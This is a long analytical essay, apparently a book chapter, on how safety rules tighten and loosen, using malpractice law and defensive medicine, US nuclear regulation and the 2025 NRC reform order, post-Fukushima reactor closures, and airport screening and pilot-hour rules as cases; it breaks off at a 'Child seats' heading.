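Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the patients studied. Older people are much less likely to sue, so a change in the law may matter less to their doctors. Stockley (2019), in *How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending*, reviewed the evidence for the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of federal legislation. The review concluded that damages caps cut spending by about 1% for privately insured patients and some younger patients on Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. The effect on Medicare was uncertain. In Stockley's own analysis of Medicare, caps seemed to reduce spending in acute hospitals but increase spending on nursing and home care by more. A study of hospitals alone would therefore have found evidence of defensive medicine that did not appear in total Medicare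 spending.

Defensive doctors avoid risky patients as well as ordering needless scans. When the threat of lawsuits falls, one doctor may stop ordering those scans while another starts accepting risky patients, so total spending may stay about the same even though both have changed how they practise.

Payment is a rival explanation for overuse. Many American doctors earn more when they do more, so a needless test may bring in income as well as protect against a lawsuit, and the income remains when the threat of a lawsuit is removed. Military doctors are more often on salary, which may be why immunity affected their testing when much stronger legal protection did not affect testing in Texas emergency departments. Payment would also help explain why, after the later caps, spending rose on doctors' services, which Medicare pays for one by one, but not on hospital stays, for which it mostly pays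 a fixed price.

Payment does not explain everything. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* that after the caps of the 2000s, doctors ordered more imaging but did not perform more heart procedures, and probably performed fewer. If doctors ordered scans out of fear of lawsuits and operated for money, the caps should have led to less imaging and more procedures.

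### Caps, guidelines and no-fault compensation

Most states changed their malpractice laws during crises in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s and the early 2000s, when premiums or payouts jumped. These laws eased the pressure on doctors. Doctors could see their bills rising and had associations to lobby for them, but patients who received needless scans had no lobby.

Damages caps, the most popular reform, reduce a cost that doctors mostly do not pay. More than 70% of claims end without any payment to the patient, and insurance usually covers the rest. Kessler estimated that for elderly heart patients, cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment by about 6%, and resolving claims six months sooner would reduce hospital costs by 2.8%, without harming patients. These are projections from a model, but they suggest that making claims quicker and less burdensome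 to defend may reduce defensive medicine more than capping damages would.

Courtemanche and Garuccio are more favourable to caps. Their review, which the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, concludes that caps reduce overall spending without generally making patients worse off. The conclusion about spending is stronger than their evidence, since two of the better-designed studies they cite found that caps increased Medicare's spending on doctors. They also list studies in which caps were followed by more deaths from medical complications and more non-fatal safety incidents. They acknowledge that this literature leaves out the losses of malpractice victims, so abolishing liability altogether would look like a success.

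Inflation can also make a cap stricter without any change in the law. California's $250,000 limit for pain and suffering dated from 1975 and had lost about four-fifths of its value by the time the state agreed to raise it in 2022. Colorado replaced its $300,000 limit in January 2025, according to the American Medical Association (2026).

*Guideline protection*, or a "safe harbour", gives doctors a defence in court if they followed an approved guideline. A doctor could then skip a scan the guideline did not call for. Maine tried this in a few specialties in the 1990s, and defendants hardly ever used the defence. In 2014 Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and judged that a safe harbour would have changed the result in very few. But old claims cannot show how many tests doctors would have skipped if they had felt safer.

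States that stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard provide better evidence that doctors follow the standard courts apply. Frakes reported in the *American Economic Review* in 2013 that, after the change, the gap between these states' rates of various treatments and tests and the national rates shrank by 30 to 50%, with no change in patients' health. Legally protecting doctors who follow guidelines might therefore reduce overuse, provided the guidelines recommend less care than doctors now give.

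*No-fault compensation* pays injured patients from a fund without requiring proof that anyone was negligent. New Zealand introduced it in 1974 and barred patients from suing for compensation for the injuries it covers. A similar scheme could help many of the negligently injured patients who get nothing from American courts. But New Zealanders can still complain to the authorities that discipline doctors, and Wayne Cunningham and Susan Dovey (2006) interviewed doctors there who had begun to practise defensively after a complaint. The interviews suggest that doctors fear blame as well as damages, though they cannot show how common defensive practice is.

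### Whether practice loosens when the threat falls

Waxman and colleagues followed emergency departments for six to eight years and found that testing did not fall after strong reforms, as it should have if fear of lawsuits were the only thing that kept doctors ordering extra tests. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2025), cited by Courtemanche and Garuccio, found that the caps on damages North Carolina and Tennessee adopted in 2011 had no effect on testing. Attitudes may change more easily. Kessler and McClellan found in 1997 that doctors in states that limited liability reported a relative decline in liability's influence on their practice, although a later comparison of states found little connection between the law and doctors' fears.

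Military doctors did not practise purely from habit, since base hospitals treated soldiers, who could not sue, less intensively than family members, who could. But these doctors had long worked under that rule and had no old habit to change. When base hospitals closed, soldiers moved from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could, so that part of the study measured how care expands when the threat of a lawsuit appears. Waxman and colleagues measured what happens when the threat recedes, and found almost no change. The two studies covered patients of different ages and doctors who were paid differently, so the contrast proves little, but it is what we would expect if care expands under the threat of lawsuits more readily than it contracts afterwards.

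Malpractice law may help preserve the habit. Courts compare a doctor with other doctors, so once most doctors order a particular scan, leaving it out begins to look like negligence. The first doctors to scan less have to take that risk. Doctors also learn the habit early. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* cites a Chicago survey in which 92% of fourth-year medical students and 96% of doctors in their third year of specialist training reported taking extra measures of little clinical value.

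## Nuclear power rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

By the 1970s American nuclear companies were complaining of "ratcheting", by which they meant that the government kept adding safety requirements, often at plants already under construction, and hardly ever withdrew one. Unlike patients who never hear of a drug, these companies knew what each requirement cost them and could afford lawyers. In the 1980s they won a rule that makes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) justify its demands. The NRC, which took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, has been rewriting its regulations on the president's orders since May 2025.

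### Changes to half-built plants

A utility needed two licences for a reactor. It got a construction permit based on a preliminary design, with much of the detailed engineering still to do, and applied for an operating licence when the plant was nearly finished. The regulator could issue new requirements in between, and a utility that resisted them risked finishing a plant it could not run. Crews therefore tore out pipes and cables they had recently installed, while interest on the construction loans built up.

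Some requirements followed real accidents. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he accidentally set fire to the insulation around cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once because cables for main and backup equipment ran close together. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told older plants to separate such cables or protect them from fire. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. People nearby received very little radiation. The NRC issued no new operating licences for most of a year, then required better control rooms, more training, new instruments and evacuation plans.

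These changes addressed faults the accidents had exposed. The industry's decline began before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules

The physicist Bernard Cohen gave the best-known account of ratcheting in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). Cohen reported that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. Chicago's utility paid $146 per kilowatt for reactors finished in 1970–71 and $1,880 for reactors finished in 1985–87. Consumer prices roughly tripled over those years, so the reactors' real cost rose a little more than fourfold. Cohen blamed ratcheting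 for a fourfold increase in cost, apart from inflation, which leaves almost none of the real increase to be explained by bad management, falling productivity or any other cause.

Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and critic of the industry, had offered a less political explanation in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He compared 46 reactors finished during the 1970s and found that their real cost per kilowatt rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, while that of coal plants rose by 68%. Reactor costs rose with the number of reactors in the country. Komanoff reasoned that regulators were trying to stop the total risk from growing. If each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, 50 reactors will have one every 20 years on average, and 100 reactors will have one every 10. To keep accidents equally rare, regulators must halve the risk at each plant. More operating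 experience also revealed more faults. On this view, much of the tightening was a reasonable response to a growing industry.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down nuclear construction costs item by item in a 2020 paper in *Joule*. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They then studied the reactor containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Roughly a third of that increase came from changes in engineering and design, which include both safety rules and other improvements, so the rules alone probably account for less than a third. Much of the rest came from workers installing less material per hour.

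But the effects of safety rules are hard to separate from other causes. When a new requirement arrives during construction, engineers redraw plans while crews wait, and this appears in the accounts as higher indirect costs and lower productivity. The study may therefore understate the effect of regulation, which Cohen overstated. Plant Vogtle in Georgia suggests that construction problems alone can cause large overruns. Its two new reactors cost more than twice the original estimate, even though they used a newer procedure in which the NRC approves the design and operation before construction starts.

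### Radiation doses and the missing stopping point

Plants must keep each worker's radiation dose below 5 rem a year and the dose to any member of the public below 0.1 rem. (Americans get about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) For half a century, a principle known as ALARA has also required plants to keep doses *as low as reasonably achievable*, even when they are already below those limits.

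ALARA is based on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. In its July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, the NRC explains that studies of atomic bomb survivors and others support the model down to about 10 rem. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, and one rem adds about 0.06 percentage points, based on the risk figure the NRC uses.

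If the linear no-threshold model is right, cutting a dose from 0.2 rem to 0.1 prevents as much cancer as cutting it from 5.0 to 4.9. Every cut then has some benefit, however low the dose already is, and the standard of "as low as reasonably achievable" limits further cuts only by requiring that they be reasonable. Jack Devanney, an engineer, argued in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that regulators can call any expense reasonable while nuclear power remains cheaper than its rivals, so safety spending absorbs whatever cost advantage it has.

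With a price on radiation, a plant could decide when to stop adding protection without any change to the model. In 2022 the NRC valued each *person-rem* avoided (one rem to one person) at $5,200, which is about $9 million per life multiplied by a risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem. Suppose 100 workers each receive 0.1 rem a year, or 10 person-rem in all, and each extra shield halves their dose. The first shield avoids 5 person-rem a year, worth $26,000. The second is worth $13,000 a year and the third $6,500. If a shield costs $10,000 a year, the plant should buy two, whereas without a price on radiation a manager could keep buying them indefinitely.

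In 1975 the regulator had set such a price, $1,000 per person-rem, for decisions about plant emissions. But the NRC says companies' own spending benchmarks are generally far higher. It partly blames fear of enforcement for turning a test of reasonableness into an expectation that plants will use any available means of reducing doses. A manager who declines an available reduction may have to defend the decision to an inspector.

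The dose limits themselves have not followed the pattern of tightening after accidents. Around 1990, an international commission of radiation experts cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept 5. In 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC's commissioners again refused to lower the limit, and in 2016 the agency abandoned a wider plan to adopt the international commission's newer methods.

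### Deaths after the reactors closed

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 led to much stronger restrictions in Japan and Germany. Japan stopped its reactors one by one for inspection, and local opposition and new standards kept them shut. None ran from September 2013 to August 2015. Germany had extended its reactors' lives in 2010, but within days of the accident the government ordered the oldest ones to stop. The last three closed in April 2023.

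Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect of higher electricity prices in Japan. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, by up to 38%. They estimated that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that this led to 1,280 extra deaths in very cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country fared the same, the total would be nearly 4,600. They contrasted this with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the Fukushima plant.

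Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka examined the same period and found extra deaths in hot weather, which they attributed to government campaigns urging people to save electricity by using less air conditioning. Regions with higher prices often had strict savings targets too, so neither study can fully separate the effects of prices and campaigns, and adding the two totals could count some deaths twice. Both studies are still evidence that cutting the power supply suddenly is dangerous, even though people who died in cold homes could not have known that a reactor closure was to blame.

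Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records and machine learning to predict how each power station would have run if Germany had kept open the reactors it closed after Fukushima. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost power. In an early version of their paper, they attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the extra air pollution. In the published version (2022), they estimate the total cost of the closures at €3–8 billion a year and conclude that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident could think them worthwhile.

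The hardest part of such a study is deciding what would have happened otherwise. Supporters of the German policy reply that closing reactors helped build political support for wind and solar power, which the hourly model takes as given. The difficulty is greater in a 2019 calculation by Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato, who estimated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Their estimate assumes each country could have cut fossil fuels by the same amount. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues had objected to an earlier calculation of this kind because it compared nuclear power with fossil fuels but not with renewables or energy saving.

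Even so, Germany's closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented, unless a serious accident was far more likely than most engineers believe. Japan has since partly reversed course, restarting 14 reactors by the end of 2024. The high price of imported fuel was obvious to Japanese governments and utilities, even if the deaths were not.

### Making the regulator justify a new requirement

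A *backfit* is a change the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule on backfits in 1970 but seldom applied it formally. The NRC wrote a stricter one in 1985, too late for most of the plants that ratcheting had affected. Under this rule, NRC staff must show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. A change that brings only a trivial gain does not meet this standard, even if the gain is worth more than the change costs.

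Suppose a severe accident would cause $100 billion of damage and a flood barrier would cut the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The barrier would then prevent an expected $1 million of damage a year. If it costs $20 million, it pays for itself at a plant with 30 years left to run. At a plant with 10 years left, it pays for itself only if the accident would cause at least $200 billion of damage.

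The NRC can skip this analysis if a change is needed to make a plant comply with existing rules or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or if the agency is redefining what counts as adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the industry, challenged the 1985 rule in court. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what was adequate. The court held that the law forbids this but allows the agency to weigh costs when it requires more than adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year.

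Much therefore depends on how the agency uses the exceptions. In 2015 NRC staff ordered changes at two Illinois plants, saying the plants did not comply with existing rules, although the agency had previously approved the arrangements. The owner appealed, and the NRC's senior manager withdrew the order in 2016.

After Fukushima, exceptions to the backfit rule let the agency act quickly. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to obtain portable pumps and generators, and it ordered reactors with designs like Fukushima's to install reliable vents. It called both measures necessary for adequate protection. The commissioners could not agree that new gauges for spent fuel pools met that standard, so they exempted the order requiring them from the backfit rule.

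Later proposals had to pass the test, and several failed. NRC staff recommended filters on the vents to trap radioactive material, although the benefits they could quantify were less than the cost. The commissioners declined to require filters in 2013 and ended work on the idea in 2015. In 2014 they decided not to make plants move spent fuel out of crowded pools sooner. Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel argued in *Science* in 2017 that the spent fuel analysis was badly skewed because it left out terrorism and any damage more than 50 miles away. If they are right, the NRC rejected a measure that would have passed had the analysis included both.

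The NRC's commissioners voted on the post-Fukushima rule in January 2019. Staff had proposed requiring plants to protect their new emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes as recalculated after the accident, which at many sites were worse than the plant's designers had assumed. The commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two, along with some requirements for training and drills. The majority said that the backfit rule did not support these requirements and that the agency could deal with plants individually. The dissenters thought it absurd to learn that a flood could be higher than assumed and not require protection against it.

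The backfit rule slows the addition of new requirements but does nothing to remove old ones, since the NRC need not show that existing rules are still worth their cost. The agency has occasionally removed one anyway. It strengthened its hydrogen rules after Three Mile Island, but in 2003 it stopped requiring devices that recombine hydrogen with oxygen after an accident. Risk studies had shown that the devices were unnecessary in milder accidents and too slow to help in severe ones.

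### The 2025 order

Congress began pushing for looser regulation in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it, he accused the agency of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the downsides of doing so. The order directed the NRC to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months, finish it within eighteen, by 23 November 2026, and decide new applications within 18 months. It also called for "stringent thresholds" before the agency can demand design changes during construction. Such demands were the original complaint about ratcheting.

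In March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the agency planned 21 proposed rules and several final ones. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the NRC did not expect to complete its two most important revisions, on radiation and on reactor licensing, until February 2027. It has finished more of the procedural changes:

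| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate licensing framework for advanced reactors, under a 2019 law | Final, March 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy and War Department reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings on objections to a licence | Final, October 2026 |
| Removal of ALARA | Proposed, July 2026 |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | Proposed, July 2026 |

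The hearings rule aims to settle most disputes in about a year, partly by starting hearings before NRC staff finish their technical review. The rule leaves the safety standards for a licence unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC also gave some rules an expiry date (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*).

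The NRC disagreed with the claim in the president's order that the linear model of radiation risk lacks a sound scientific basis. It considers the model the best available basis for regulation, citing a 2020 analysis which found that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers. It therefore proposes to keep the model and the dose limits and drop only ALARA. Companies would instead have to take set precautions as doses rise. The main ones are training for workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Companies could also reject further measures as too expensive, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit.

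A fixed price would be an improvement on an open-ended duty, but the NRC could have attached one to ALARA instead of abolishing it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the agency considered only clarifying the principle but concluded that this would not solve the problem. Besides eliminating ALARA, the proposal would allow higher public dose limits in particular cases, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that it would raise the dose limits for radioactive emissions. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

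The NRC estimates savings of only $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, including hospitals and other users of radioactive material. Even if all of it went to the country's 94 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Existing plants may keep their current programmes, and the NRC left out some benefits it could not quantify. In McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says he expects little change at existing plants but faster progress for companies designing small reactors. That may happen, but the figures give little support to the idea that ALARA is what makes today's plants expensive.

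The NRC had already heard much of the case against ALARA by 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish the principle. Commenters said ALARA had imposed excessive costs and held back innovation, and the agency replied that companies only had to take reasonable measures. The 2026 proposal says the principle still requires only that, but that practice has departed from it. No new discovery about radiation explains the change. The order gave the agency a reason to reconsider and meant that someone else would share any blame.

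### Safety and independence

Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as an independent commission so that its safety decisions would not depend on who was president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. Trump's order for new NRC rules told the agency to work on them with the White House budget office and with DOGE, his cost-cutting group. The NRC now sends its rules to the budget office before publishing them and again before making them final, according to a tracker from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). When members of the public asked about the agency's independence at a meeting on the new rules, the NRC restated its legal authority and invited them to comment on the rules as they appeared.

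Zhang quotes Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who accuses the NRC of following the wishes of the White House and of companies that would profit. The evidence is mixed. The NRC openly contradicted the order on the linear model. It also softened an instruction to consider only new risks when a company submits a design that the Energy or War Department has already tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that, under the final rule, applicants must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the tested reactor that could affect safety.

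Faster decisions also risk missing safety problems. The order enforces its deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge, and it requires staff cuts. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline seem to have caused more safety problems later. A problem missed in a reactor's review could persist for the decades the reactor runs.

The order also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress made permanent in 1957, to the minimum the law allows. Gayed (2026) reports in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* that a new rule ends the committee's compulsory review of licence renewals, with comments open until 17 December. The NRC issued it as a "direct final rule", a shortened procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial. Outside advisers supported the FDA's decision to end compulsory clozapine tests. With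 less outside review, the NRC will find it harder to show that loosening its own rules is safe.

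## Airport screening, pilot hours and child seats

Closing nuclear reactors exposed people to other dangers, such as cold homes and coal smoke. Restrictions on flying can do the same, because some people drive instead, and driving is much more dangerous per mile. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flight safety in the United States, used this argument when it declined to require child seats for infants. The argument also applies to airport screening, which governments tightened after 2001, and possibly to the flight experience that Congress required of new airline pilots after a crash in 2009.

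### Shoes

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, but others on board overpowered him. American screeners soon began asking passengers to take off their shoes. Travel Weekly's *It's official* dates the formal requirement to 2006. The requirement lasted until 8 July 2025.

Passengers could all see the delay caused by the shoe rule, because they stood in the queue. If taking off shoes added 30 seconds for each of 900 million passengers a year, it took 7.5 million hours annually. But few people will campaign over 30 seconds, whereas an official who dropped the requirement would have had to answer for the next shoe bomb. The danger was also real, because a metal detector cannot find explosives. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress set up after the September 11 attacks, tested and rejected machines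 for scanning shoes while passengers wore them.

The TSA first loosened the shoe-removal rule for people it considered low-risk. It let children 12 and under keep their shoes on from 2011, and people 75 and over from 2012. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports that members of PreCheck, who pay about $78 every five years, have kept theirs on since 2013. Applicants must give fingerprints and pass a background check. PreCheck is a form of *trusted access*, meaning looser restrictions for people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It probably reduced the pressure for a general change, since the frequent flyers with most reason to complain could pay to avoid the rule.

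When the requirement ended, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem credited new technology and extra layers of screening, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). But the change applied at every American airport even though their equipment differed, as Ali (2025) notes in *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, so technology can explain only part of it. Many other countries had already stopped asking passengers to remove their shoes, and PreCheck members had kept theirs on for twelve years. Both precedents made the change easier to defend, although neither proved it safe, because PreCheck members had passed a background check and shoe bombers are very rare anywhere.

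### Liquids

In August 2006 British police arrested a group who planned to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives in soft-drink bottles. Airports in Britain and the United States immediately banned almost all liquids from the cabin. Within three months both countries and the EU had settled on a limit of about 100 millilitres (3.4 US ounces) per container, with all containers in one small clear bag. The limit then barely changed for sixteen years. In March 2020 the TSA made an exception for hand sanitiser, allowing 12-ounce bottles because of Covid.

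Older X-ray machines take a flat picture and cannot reliably distinguish water from a liquid explosive. In 2010 the EU legislated to end the limit on liquids by April 2013, expecting airports to have better machines by then. The airports did not have them in time, and the EU postponed the change. From 2014 it only required airports to screen certain liquids, such as medicines and duty-free goods.

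The machines that eventually allowed larger liquid containers use computed tomography (CT), as hospital CT scans do. They X-ray a bag from many angles, and software builds a three-dimensional image and estimates the density of the contents. In December 2022 the British government told major airports to install them by June 2024, after which passengers would be able to carry liquids in containers of up to two litres. Several smaller airports finished early and dropped the 100-millilitre limit. In June 2024 the government reimposed the limit at those airports while the new systems were improved. The EU did the same that September at airports with scanners of this type, citing a technical problem.

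Officials went back to the old safeguard both times because they doubted its replacement, not because of an attack or known plot. In July 2025 the EU cleared one model of scanner for larger containers, and Edinburgh and Birmingham airports lifted the limit the same month. Heathrow followed in January 2026. Passengers still have to check what each airport allows, because many airports do not have an approved scanner.

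The United States has moved more slowly, although many of its airports have CT scanners. In September 2026, CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* reported that officials expected to allow full water bottles soon for some PreCheck members, while keeping the 3.4-ounce limit on other liquids. Two days later, Margolis (2026) reported in *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers* that the change was still under consideration.

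CT scanners let officials relax the limit without accepting more danger or admitting that it had been too strict. But passengers must wait for the machines to be installed, and the TSA has said that equipping every American checkpoint could take until the early 2040s.

A restriction can be harder to relax when there is no new machine to justify the change. In March 2013 the TSA announced that it would allow small pocketknives on planes, arguing that locked cockpit doors had made the knives much less dangerous and that screeners should concentrate on explosives. Flight attendants and members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan in June.

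### Passengers who drove instead

The best-known estimate of how many people have driven instead of flying because of airport security comes from *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007), a study of the screening of checked bags for explosives. Congress required this screening by the end of 2002, and at most airports passengers had to queue again while staff tested their luggage. Airports began screening at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in passenger numbers at airports that had started with the change at airports that had not.

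An airport might have lost passengers for a local reason other than screening. The researchers therefore also counted connecting passengers at the same airports, who did not go through screening again. If local problems had caused the fall, the number of connecting passengers should have fallen too.

Screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. It had no detectable effect on connecting passengers. On trips of under 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, screening reduced passenger numbers by about 16%. The method cannot isolate the effect of removing shoes, which began at most airports at about the same time.

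Blalock and colleagues then estimated road deaths for the last quarter of 2002:

3.2 million lost trips × 2.7 boardings per trip × 15 road deaths per million lost boardings ≈ 129 deaths

The 6% fall is fairly convincing. It matches a rough prediction from other research, in which half an hour's delay adds 3.8% to the full cost of a typical trip and each 1% of extra cost deters about 1.6% of passengers. But its margin of error runs from about 1% to 11%, which alone would put the deaths anywhere between about 30 and 230.

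The figure of 15 deaths per million boardings is weaker because it comes from the same researchers' work on driving after the September 11 attacks, when people avoided flying out of fear as well as to escape queues. It also looks too high. The median round trip in their data covered 2,430 miles. If all 3.2 million lost trips had been that long, and every traveller had driven alone at the average American risk of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 117 people would have died. But many would have stayed at home or shared a car, and those who drove were probably making shorter trips.

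The figure of 129 deaths is better read as an estimate for three months with screening everywhere. The calculation applies the 6% to all passengers, but by the researchers' own dates, 33 of the 50 busiest airports did not start screening until the very end of the year. So even if every input is right, 129 people did not die in that particular quarter.

In *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, Schneier (2013) quotes a claim that airport security causes "500 or more" extra road deaths a year. This looks like the quarterly figure multiplied by four, but Blalock and colleagues gave no such annual total. They could not measure the effect beyond early 2003 and expected passengers to return as airports made screening quicker.

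Even if screening bags caused only 50 road deaths a year, it would have to prevent the bombing of a 200-seat airliner every four years to save as many lives as were lost on the road. Screening may do this, since a bomb in a checked suitcase killed 270 people at Lockerbie in 1988, but nobody knows how many bombers it deters.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The crew had let the plane get too slow. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, the captain pulled it back, although the standard response is to push it forward. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed the captain's reaction. It also criticised the crew for chatting during the approach and thought tiredness had probably affected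 them.

The captain had 3,379 flight hours and the co-pilot 2,244. At the time, a new airline co-pilot needed only about 250. In August 2010 Congress required all airline pilots to hold the licence that captains already needed, which normally takes 1,500 hours. Congress also let the FAA give credit for academic training, and since 2013 the agency has accepted 750 hours from military pilots and 1,000 from pilots with a four-year aviation degree.

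Relatives of the dead had organised as the Families of Continental Flight 3407, and their repeated visits to Washington did much to get the law passed. They also campaigned for better rest, better stall training and checks on pilots' past test failures, all of which had more to do with the crash than the number of hours the pilots had flown. Randy Babbitt, a former airline captain who then led the FAA, told Congress that requiring more hours without regard to the quality of the experience was not a good way to improve pilots' skill.

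Supporters of the rule point to the safety record. After Colgan, no American airliner had a crash with mass casualties until January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington. But the safe period began more than four years before the hours requirement took effect in 2013, and the FAA also changed the rules on rest and training. European airlines have a good record too, although their co-pilots can start with roughly 200 hours. Those co-pilots usually come from intensive courses designed for airline work, so the European record does not show that American airlines could safely hire anyone with 250 hours.

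Experience does not reliably prevent the mistake the Colgan captain made. Less than four months after the Colgan crash, an Air France co-pilot with nearly 3,000 hours held his plane's nose up in a stall over the Atlantic, and 228 people died.

Training records provide more direct evidence, although they show how pilots performed in training, not whether they had accidents. In 2010 Guy Smith and colleagues published a study of 2,156 new pilots at American regional airlines. Pilots who had aviation degrees or had worked as instructors tended to do well, but those with the most hours did not do best. A later study by some of the same researchers found that pilots hired after the law took effect needed more extra training than those hired before it, but airlines were also hiring faster by then and may have had to accept weaker candidates. Some of the researchers worked at universities with flight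 schools, which benefit when pilots receive credit for degrees.

The effect on pilot supply is easier to see but hard to measure. A new pilot who flies 70 hours a month, often by teaching beginners in small planes, needs about 18 months to go from 250 hours to 1,500. Each recruit is delayed only once, so after the first 18 months, the yearly number of new pilots falls only if the extra time and expense put people off the career.

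In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that 11 of 12 regional airlines it interviewed were struggling to hire enough co-pilots. It also noted their low pay, which at some airlines was not much over $20,000 a year. Regional airlines later blamed the rule for parked planes and lost flights to small towns. But large airlines had paid thousands of pilots to retire early during the pandemic, then hired replacements from the regional ones. Regional airlines responded with big pay rises, and in 2022 some subsidiaries of American Airlines began offering new co-pilots $90 an hour. This suggests that low pay had caused much of the shortage, though the rule probably made it worse. If towns lost flights because of the rule, some residents must have driven instead, but there is no good estimate of how many.

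Attempts to loosen the rule have repeatedly failed. In 2017 a Senate committee backed a proposal by John Thune to give more credit for structured training, but Congress left it out of the aviation law it passed the next year. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 hours, and the FAA refused. A plan to count more simulator time then delayed the Senate's next aviation bill for months, and Congress dropped the plan before passing the bill in May 2024. Bryan Bedford, Republic's former chief executive, later declined to promise to keep the rule unchanged, and the Senate confirmed him as head of the FAA in July 2025 over objections from the Colgan families.

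Airlines did not get the rule cut back, though on Coffee's account of financial regulation they should have been able to, because they knew what it cost them and had lobbyists. They were opposed by bereaved families, whom many legislators had met, and by a pilots' union whose members gain when pilots are scarce. Any member of Congress who weakened the rule would also have risked blame for the next crash involving an inexperienced co-pilot, whatever its cause.

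### Child seats

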